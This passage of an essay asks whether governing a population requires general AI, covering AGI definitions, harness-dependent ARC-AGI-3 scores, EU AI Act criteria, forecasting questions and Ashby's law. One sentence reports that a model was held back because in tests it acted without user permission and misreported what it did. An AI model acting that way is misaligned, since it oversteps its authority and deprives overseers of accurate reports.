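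LeCun had made the case more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but by "general" he meant that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models approximate versions of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

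Hassabis is right that general need not mean universal, but his appeal to Turing machines doesn't separate broad systems from narrow ones. Any ordinary computer is also an approximate Turing machine, even if it runs only a chess program. Unlike that program, a person can learn another game without being reprogrammed. LeCun's standard excludes too much. If a system must handle a large share of all possible problems to count as general, a pocket calculator and a head of state are both specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes them. Fast Company (2025) reported a similar reply from other researchers, who call humans generalists by comparison with calculators.

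The two men also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are bad at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess, and airliners, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The fact that Carlsen loses to a computer is evidence about how well people play one game, which is a separate matter from how many kinds of tasks they can do. In any case, governing requires only abilities within the human range, which excludes those such as a bat's echolocation.

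### What counts as the system

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two very different scores for one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with a baseline from about 500 members of the public who had tried the games beforehand.

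ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's working memory. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

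| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

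A reader who doesn't know which harness produced a score can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI found that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations also helped Sol, raising its score on the public set of games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

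The adapter contains no information about the games. It mainly preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a few notes would also play badly. The model's dependence on the software around it is therefore not strong evidence that it has no definite breadth of its own. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and now reports both results because each is relevant to a different question.

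The practical solution is to state which combination of model and software a claim refers to, and then to look at who adapted it to the task. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze and later added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. By Chollet's reasoning, if an engineer had written these programs, they would have shown only the engineer's foresight. Because Astra wrote them during play, they are evidence of breadth in the combined system, although ARC Prize notes that the human players had no such tools.

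A government would also be using a system that combines a model with a harness and access to records. A model that lost all its reasoning between cases might answer single questions about benefits perfectly and still be unable to follow one family's claim over several years. The same model might be able to follow the claim if it had a suitable harness and access to the records.

### The dispute over Astra

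At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and asked whether he had a financial incentive.

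ARC Prize, whose test OpenAI had cited, declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. She argued that deciding which work is valuable involves a value judgement, and that no definition is stable enough to support the claim.

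The consultancy Forrester classed Astra as an early form of AGI because it could learn, collaborate and build tools. As Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains, Forrester accepted that Astra's learning lasted only a session and that its collaboration was unreliable. The AGI Society reviewed the published evidence and found it insufficient, but it distinguished abilities that nobody had tested from abilities Astra had failed to show.

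Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) suggests that people use "AGI" for three kinds of system: one that does well-defined tasks under supervision, one that can work unsupervised, and one that surpasses everybody. Brockman probably meant the first, and many of those who deny that AGI exists mean one of the others. The evidence on unsupervised work is unfavourable. In late September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done.

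That is a serious fault in a system meant to act alone, but it is not evidence that the system is narrow. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra laid out a circuit board, formatted a contract and drafted a tax return. Even if each result needed correction, these tasks cover far more than one small family. Astra is a general-purpose system at either ARC-AGI-3 score, and the disagreement is almost entirely about whether it meets the higher standard of AGI.

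A verdict on that standard would be little help to an official who wanted to use Astra for both pension claims and flood warnings, because the official would need Astra's error rate on each task. The Next Web reports that, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra was better than its predecessor at long office projects but worse at banking support and scientific programming.

### The AI effect

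People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. If the standard for generality also rises each time a machine succeeds, no machine will ever meet it.

Some people see this happening in the debate about language models. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, with Marcus as its main example. Marcus co-authored the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but in the argument over Astra he turned to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of these describe superintelligence. A 2026 commentary in Nature likewise argued that we should hold machines to the same standard as people, who are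 far from perfect, and that language models already meet it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that this argument infers intelligence from behaviour alone, which brings the debate back to Searle's question about minds.

Sometimes, though, people are right to raise the standard, as they were when Deep Blue showed that chess did not require broad intelligence. Deep Blue was narrow both before and after the match, so nobody had to reclassify it. The AI effect is therefore a much bigger problem for words like "intelligent" and "AGI" than for "narrow".

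Critics' statements from before the machine succeeded also help show whether they changed their standards afterward. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it refused to call Astra AGI. For Marcus, the obvious check is how Astra scores on the definition he helped write.

The label for an AI system can change even when the system and the tests stay the same. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "superintelligence" where they had said "artificial intelligence". Infobae reports that the order gives officials 60 days to propose a legal definition, and that until then the new word covers whatever the old one covered in federal law. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so an ordinary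 spam filter counts as a superintelligence under the order.

### Borderline cases and clear ones

Even if everyone agreed on how to count tasks and which system to test, breadth would still come in degrees. Suppose a city buys a program that only assesses housing benefit claims. Engineers extend it to disability benefit, then to pensions, school meals and parking permits. No single addition seems enough to make the program general. But if none ever is, the program will still be narrow after ten thousand additions, when it does every job in the city hall.

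This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap. One influential solution, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, is to consider every reasonable place to draw the line and count a statement as true if it is true in all of them. On every reasonable definition, a chess program is narrow and Astra is general-purpose. The benefits program with a dozen services is a borderline case because the answer depends on the definition. On each definition, some addition makes the program general-purpose, but it isn't the same addition on all of them, which is why we can't find it by looking.

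Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, holds that vague words have exact boundaries but that we cannot discover them. On his view too, we can know that the chess program is narrow, because it is far from the boundary.

Any exact cut-off is partly a convention, like a voting age. A country that lets people vote at 18 could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but not 3, because toddlers are much less mature than adults. How well a cut-off for breadth works also depends on its purpose. A city that wanted to know how many programs it had to buy could count services, but one that worried about sudden changes in the law would care more about whether a program could take on a new service by itself.

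Those two measures can conflict, which makes the borderline region larger. The benefits program might do ten thousand jobs that engineers had added by hand but be unable to learn another, while a different system might start with three and learn a fourth in an afternoon. Many systems that could plausibly govern fall into this region, including one that could run a state's finances and courts but do nothing outside public affairs. The question of whether such a system is narrow or general may have no answer until somebody stipulates one. A description of which tasks it does and what happens when it is given a new one is more informative.

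### Whether AGI is an empty concept

Some critics would abandon the idea of AGI altogether. Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. In *The Myth of AGI*, an earlier version of the argument, Mueller traces predictions of AI catastrophe to three related fallacies.

The dispute over Astra supports part of this criticism. Experts with access to the same scores reached opposite conclusions, and there was no agreed test to settle the matter. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it had more or less arrived. If a law or treaty took effect when AGI arrived but did not define AGI, the same dispute would arise in court.

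Although the line between general and narrow systems is hard to draw, knowing which kind a system is still helps us predict what it can do. If we give a language model a tenancy agreement and ask when the tenant can leave, it will give an answer, which may be wrong. A chess program cannot take the question as input. If parliament then changes the law on tenancies, an official can give the language model the new text, whereas a programmer will need to rewrite the rules of a conventional benefits program. Anyone can observe these differences without deciding whether AGI is possible.

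The difference between narrow and general systems can matter even if it is only one of degree, as a sceptic could argue. Villages and cities also differ by degree, and people still have good reasons to build underground railways only in cities. The strong claim fails because it treats the lack of an agreed threshold for AGI as a lack of any difference in breadth. Mueller's complaint about governance can still hold, since regulators who gave up waiting for AGI could monitor how many kinds of public work a system does and how much people must rework it for the next one.

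## How law and forecasting questions fix the line

Regulators and forecasters need a clear boundary between narrow and general AI. A company has to know whether a law applies to its model, and a forecasting site has to know when a question is settled so that it can score the answers. Both groups have written criteria that often replace breadth with something easier to check.

### The European definition

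The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. A model can meet this definition without performing at a human level. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before release.

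The articles of the Act don't state how many tasks make a wide range, but the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give some guidance on size. Under recital 98, a model counts as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and its developers trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means learning from data that people haven't labelled, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.

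The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) identify a general-purpose model by two facts that a company can check about its own model. The model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, must exceed 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The model must also generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, adopted this test because it concluded that it could not write a precise list of tasks.

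Compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. If its developers stopped at 2 trillion, they would have used only about an eighth of the threshold. Two trillion tokens is still hundreds of times what anyone could read in a lifetime, so recital 98 seems to make the model general while the guidelines suggest that it isn't.

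The Commission also raised the threshold during drafting. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the April 2025 consultation put it at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission raised it because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the law should cover. An unchanged model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP therefore went from presumably general to presumably not general in three months.

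The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks, which test models directly, "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

### A chatbot, a transcriber and a weather model

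The guidelines include worked examples. Three of them concern models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| Model | Listed type of output? | Result of the two checks | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text, as in a chatbot | Yes, text | General-purpose | Probably general-purpose |
| Speech transcriber | Yes, text | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
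| Weather model | No | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |

All three used the same amount of compute, so compute cannot be what separates them. The weather model fails the output check, as a chess program would. The transcriber passes both checks, but the European Commission excludes it because transcribing speech is a narrow set of tasks. A music generator that sings the user's lyrics is excluded for the same reason, even though singing counts as speech. Conversely, the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a model below the compute threshold can still qualify if it is unusually general.

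These exceptions depend on the same phrase that the two checks were meant to replace. Nobody is likely to dispute the exception for a model that only transcribes speech. But if its developer extends it to translate what it hears, summarise meetings and answer questions about them, the developer could argue that these are all parts of one job, while an official could count four distinct tasks. The guidelines contain no number that would settle this. They also aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

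The threshold is still useful in practice because it creates a presumption that a model passing both checks is general-purpose. A company that considers such a model narrow has to explain why, and most companies can tell whether the presumption applies to their model without debating what a task is.

A company that sells a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risks, and the company must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties cover how a company develops and sells a model. Other parts of the Act determine whether a ministry may use the model to decide somebody's pension claim.

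### Rules based on use

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose. The rules on systems affect people under government far more directly, and they depend mainly on what someone uses a system for.

The strictest rules are the bans in Article 5. One covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Another covers social scoring, in which someone rates people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A small statistical model that moves families down the housing waiting list when their children miss school would very probably be illegal, even though it does only one thing and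 could run on a cheap computer. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, a tier below the banned ones. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* names the list's eight areas, which include essential public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Much of the list describes government work, such as systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, systems that rank emergency calls, and systems that help judges interpret the law. It also covers systems intended to influence how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that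 people can oversee them.

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises draft guidelines from May 2026, a system on the high-risk list stays there even if an official makes the final decision. A city also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs. Suppose one program estimates a claimant's income, a second checks where they live and a third combines the results into a recommendation. If the joint output materially influences the decision, the draft guidelines treat all three as a single system. The law can therefore regulate a collection of narrow programs as one system, whether or not the collection is general.

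Narrowness does matter in one exception. Under Article 6, a system in a listed area may escape the high-risk category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents, and does not profile people. "Narrow" here describes the task rather than the software, so a general language model that only sorted benefit claims by type could qualify, but a program built specifically to decide those claims could not.

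El-Mhamdi and colleagues find it absurd that the Act restricts some specialised models more than models with general capabilities, and they blame lobbying by the companies that make large models. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye. The comparison doesn't quite fit the Act's rules on use. If one city assesses benefit claims with a purpose-built program and another does so with a general model, both uses are high-risk.

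Their objection is stronger against the reliance on intended purpose. A company can sell a general chatbot without listing benefit decisions among its purposes, even though the chatbot could make them. The Act deals with this by shifting responsibility to whoever changes the purpose. For a public body, a change of use matters more than most changes to the model. A city that starts using an ordinary chatbot to decide claims takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. But it could retrain the chatbot on its own records without becoming the provider of a new general-purpose model, unless the retraining used more than a third of the original compute.

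The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It keeps the definition of a general-purpose model and the list of high-risk uses, but from 2 December 2026 it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also postpones the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The older bans have applied since February 2025, so in October 2026 social scoring is already illegal, while a benefits office can still use a high-risk system that does not meet the new standards. Systems that public authorities were using before the high-risk duties take effect have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first.

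The amendment makes supervision depend partly on breadth. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises the system. Exceptions include the administration of justice.

The Act has no category for a system that governs a whole population. Each of the system's uses, from paying pensions to ranking emergency calls, would raise a separate legal question. Its purely military and national security work would fall outside the Act.

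### What forecasters count as general

Forecasters have to define an event clearly enough for people to agree later on whether it has happened. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has two long-running questions on general AI. The easier one asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" system. The system has to do all of the following:

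- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences, such as working out what "it" means in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
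- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and deliberately ask difficult questions. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

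Both questions require a single unified system, not a set of specialised programs joined together for these tasks. The system should also be able to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game. This requirement matters for governing because a state that ran entirely on well-coordinated narrow programs would not resolve either question.

Surveys more often define AGI by comparing machines with human workers. AI Impacts, a research group, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone has adopted them, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

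The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports the views of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Respondents predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the question is settled by collective judgement rather than a test result.

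| Question | Median date | When and whom |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | October 2023, survey of 2,778 AI researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2047 | April–May 2026, superforecasters |
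| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050 | April–May 2026, expert panel |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The expert panel's median estimate for the chance of that was 80%. If we combine the two medians, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the year by which the experts consider AGI more likely than not must be later than 2050.

### Why the dates differ

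The two Metaculus questions show most clearly how much a definition can change a forecast. Their medians, produced by the same method and taken from the same month, are a little over four years apart. Most of that gap probably comes from the criteria, especially the model car and the harder Turing test, although the two groups of forecasters are not identical.

The earlier date, August 2028, is partly a forecast of when someone will run the tests under these exact conditions and announce the result, or when Metaculus will accept something close to them. A language model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, and few laboratories have a commercial reason to spend 100 hours on Montezuma's Revenge. Even this date may therefore seem late, given that current systems are far beyond school mathematics.

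The expert panel's date is about 18 years after the later Metaculus date. The difference in definitions must explain some of this gap, since outperforming strong professionals in every desk-based occupation is much harder than passing four tests. It may not explain all of the gap, because the forecasters, the form of the question and the way the answer is decided also differ.

The AI Impacts surveys show how large these other effects can be. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, under the same definition. Systems such as ChatGPT had appeared in between. An answer from October 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what the same researchers would answer now. The superforecasters also gave 2047 in 2026, but they were answering a different question and had about two and a half more years of evidence.

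Wording can matter even more. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The median answer was nevertheless 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports both results. Respondents may have pictured something harder when they thought of whole jobs, but forecasts for two nearly equivalent definitions should not differ this much. A difference of 10 or 20 years between surveys is therefore weak evidence that AGI means something different in each.

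### Forecasting AI in public office

None of these definitions refers to governing. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be bad at balancing a budget. It could also fail them because it cannot build a model car, even if it could run a treasury well. The two survey definitions come closer, since they cover the work of tax inspectors, judges and policy advisers. But they require machines to do everything else well too, which is a higher standard than governing needs. AI Impacts also disregards the advantage of being human, which may be considerable in public office because voters must be willing to accept whoever governs them.

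A forecasting question about AI in government would need to separate the legal title from the work. If it asked only when an AI would hold public office, a parliament could resolve it by giving the title of commissioner to a pension formula. If the law required a human officeholder, the question would stay open even if a mayor signed every decision a chatbot proposed. A more informative question would specify which public body the system runs, how many kinds of decision it makes and how often officials overrule it. It would also have to state whether several narrow programs working together count as one system. Metaculus excludes such combinations from its questions on general AI, but excluding them from a question about governing would assume part of the answer.

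## The tasks that governing a population consists of

A government has to get people to do things they would not otherwise do, such as pay tax, obey a speed limit or stay at home during an epidemic. It also has to decide what to ask of them. This involves many separate tasks, and a machine may be able to do some of them but not others.

### Power as a set of tasks

*The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021), an unpublished paper on how AI could help people exercise power, starts from a definition by the political scientist Robert Dahl. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that exercising this power usually takes work. To enforce a speed limit, for example, somebody has to watch the road, judge whether a driver broke the rule and send the fine. If a machine does these tasks faster or more cheaply,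 A can control more people or more of what they do. The US government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census but two years to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census, because it had begun to use punched-card machines.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe four main ways to intervene in someone's behaviour:

- A restriction makes an action impossible or very difficult. The gates of a medieval city kept out travellers whom the gatekeeper had not approved.
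- An incentive attaches a reward or a punishment to an action, as a fine does.
- An instruction tells people what to do in the situation they are in, on the assumption that they will comply. Before the telegraph, governments had to let distant diplomats and naval captains use their own judgement. Afterwards, one US admiral complained of being "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire".
- Persuasion leads people to act voluntarily. In March 2020 England's health service sent daily text messages to more than a million people at high risk from COVID-19, as part of an effort to get them to isolate for at least 12 weeks.

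All four involve collecting data, processing it to decide on a response, and acting. A speed camera collects data by bouncing radio waves off a car and photographing it. Computers then work out the speed, compare it with the limit, read the number plate and find the driver's address. The last step is to send the driver a letter demanding payment.

AI contributes mainly to the processing. Shevlane and Dafoe pick out four capabilities useful for every kind of intervention: analysing varied data such as images, speech and text; identifying individuals; evaluating behaviour against a rule or category; and predicting how people will respond. Suppose a program detects from video whether people in a queue are standing two metres apart. Its output could close a gate, trigger a fine, send a steward or play a polite reminder.

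Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI is a "general-purpose power technology", one that changes how people exercise power in many different settings. The term describes AI as a whole, and individual systems can still be narrow. They put walls, doors and locks in the same class, although a lock does only one thing. Most of their examples of AI are also narrow, such as programs that recognise faces or rate the politeness of an email. An organisation could use dozens of these programs to control people in different ways without owning a general system.

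Being able to perform a task does not by itself give anyone power. A resident who set up a speed camera in the front garden could send out the same letters as the police, but nobody would have to pay, because the resident has no legal authority. Shevlane and Dafoe call such assets "background power resources", which also include money and reputation. States and large companies already have most of these resources, so Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to strengthen existing authorities in many areas rather than spread power more widely.

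Their account explains how A gets B to do what A wants, but not how A should choose goals. The speed camera enforces a limit that somebody else chose. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the local government has to find out whether cameras reduce accidents, decide where to put them and choose the speed that triggers a fine. Somebody also has to decide how much extra travelling time is acceptable to save a life.

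### Four levels of governing

We can sort this work into four levels, each of which adds tasks to the one before. This is a working division rather than an established classification.

| Level | Definition | Tasks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Shifting one belief or behaviour in a population through one channel | Choosing a message and an audience, and measuring the response |
| Administration | Applying rules that others have set to individual cases | Establishing facts, interpreting rules, handling exceptions and imposing consequences |
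| Policy-setting | Choosing the rules that best serve a goal that others have set | Predicting the effects of possible rules, comparing them and revising the choice |
| Government | Setting and trading off goals across all areas of public life, with authority, and answering events nobody foresaw | Choosing goals, weighing them against each other, recognising new problems and keeping the authority to act |

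Higher-level tasks are not always harder. Deciding one disputed asylum claim, which is administration, may take more skill than choosing the fine for an overdue library book, which is policy-setting.

### A city rationing water

Suppose a city of 400,000 people has 7.2 billion litres of water left in its reservoir and expects no rain for 120 days. People use an average of 200 litres a day each, or 80 million litres altogether, so the water will last only 90 days. To make it last 120, the city has to cut the average to 150 litres.

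At the level of influence, a program could send text messages asking people to take shorter showers. It would try several wordings on different households, compare their water use a week later and keep the wording that saved the most water. A narrow program can do this without any information about why the city wants to save water. How much such messages change behaviour would have to be measured.

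Administration begins once the council sets a limit, say 180 litres a day for each person, with a fine for exceeding it. A program can read the meters, look up how many people live at each address and issue the fines. It could also reduce the flow to a house, send a repair crew to a leak or post a reminder. Most cases need only arithmetic, but one household is over the limit because someone is having dialysis at home, another because a pipe burst, and a third because it has a lodger who isn't on the register. If the council exempts "essential medical use", somebody has to decide what that covers. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about courts, where applying a phrase such as "reasonable care" requires background knowledge and strong reasoning. The city could give the ordinary cases to a narrow program and the rest to officials or a general model.

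Policy-setting means choosing the limit itself. Suppose half the residents use 120 litres a day and the other half use 280. If everyone obeys a limit of 180, the average falls to 150. If one in five of the heavy users ignores it, the average is 160 and the water runs out about a week too soon. The council would then need a limit of 155 to bring the average back to 150, but a stricter limit might lead more people to ignore it. A program could compare thousands of combinations of limits, prices and fines if somebody gave it a goal and a good model of how residents behave. Much of the knowledge such a model needs is scattered among the residents.

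Somebody also has to choose the goal of making the water last 120 days. The city government has to divide the water between homes, farms and a power station that needs it for cooling. It could bring in more by tanker, but the money would have to come from schools or hospitals. A neighbouring town may ask for help. Meter readings aren't enough to make these decisions, which involve comparing things like a farmer's harvest and a child's education. Then, on the fortieth day, a court strikes down the fines and protesters block the tankers. A program built to adjust water limits has no way to represent a court ruling. Somebody has to recognise that the problem has changed, find a lawful alternative and get people to accept it.

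Breadth increases most at this last level. The first three levels all concern water use, although exceptions bring in some medicine and housing law. A program that works only on water use could be excellent at setting policy and still be fairly narrow. Government covers many subjects by definition, and its decisions in one affect the others.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

People often argue that society is so complex that only something equally complex could govern it. The best-known formal version of this argument comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) set out a law that limits what any regulator can achieve. A regulator here is anything meant to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat that controls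 the temperature of a room.

Ashby's "variety" is the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a regulator faces 64 kinds of disturbance and has 8 possible responses. A table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response can show the outcome of every combination. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes.

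As *Ashby Ch 11*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, explains, a regulator that wants the same outcome in every row must choose a new column each time. With 8 columns, it runs out after 8 rows. One outcome can therefore cover at most 8 of the 64 disturbances, so the regulator can at best hold the outcomes to 64/8 = 8 kinds. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

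Here V is the logarithm of the number of outcomes (O), disturbances (D) or responses (R). In base 2, the units are bits. The 64 disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the 8 responses have 3, so the outcomes have at least 3 bits, which means at least 8 different outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the regulator would need 64 responses.

This limit describes the best case, and a regulator with 64 responses will still do badly if it can't tell the disturbances apart or chooses the wrong response. It may also need fewer responses than the formula suggests, since 8 different outcomes are no problem if all of them are acceptable. For example, a city does not need to keep its reservoir at exactly the same level every day.

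The assumption about the columns matters most when we apply Ashby's law to a government. Opening a reserve reservoir may solve a water shortage equally well whether the cause is a burst main, a hot week or a festival. If the result is the same, the three events count as one disturbance. There is no agreed count of the disturbances a society faces, for much the same reason that there is no agreed count of tasks. We therefore can't use the law to work out how many responses a government must have.

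### Variety and breadth

Even with such a number, the law would not show that governing requires a general system, because variety measures how many different responses a system can make, not how many kinds of task it can do. A water valve with 1,024 settings has 10 bits of variety and does only one job. A general language model has one bit if the software around it lets it answer only "approve" or "refuse". Several narrow systems can also produce a lot of variety together. If one program controls the reservoir gates, another the price of water and a third the pressure in the pipes, and each has four settings, they have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint responses. We cannot tell from the law whether they would choose a sensible combination.

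Breadth becomes important when a disturbance isn't in the table. The law relates a known list of disturbances to a known list of responses, but the court ruling in the drought adds a new row, and perhaps none of the existing columns leads to an acceptable outcome. In that case, more valve settings would not help, and somebody has to invent a new kind of response, which is close to what Chollet means by broad generalisation.

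### What the centre can leave to others

A regulator doesn't have to deal with every disturbance itself. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article on Ashby's principle, adds a term for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances passively before the regulator has to act:

$$V_E \ge V_D - V_R - K$$

E stands for the outcomes the regulator cares about, and K is the variety the buffer removes. A reservoir is a buffer because it lets a city ignore a dry day. If buffering halves the number of distinct disturbances from 64 to 32, K is 1 bit, and 8 responses can in principle limit the outcomes to 4 kinds.

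Ashby summed up his law by saying that only variety can destroy variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that variety can also fall without a regulator. It gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. These two actions are normally enough for it to end up somewhere favourable, even though its environment contains many kinds of food and poison.

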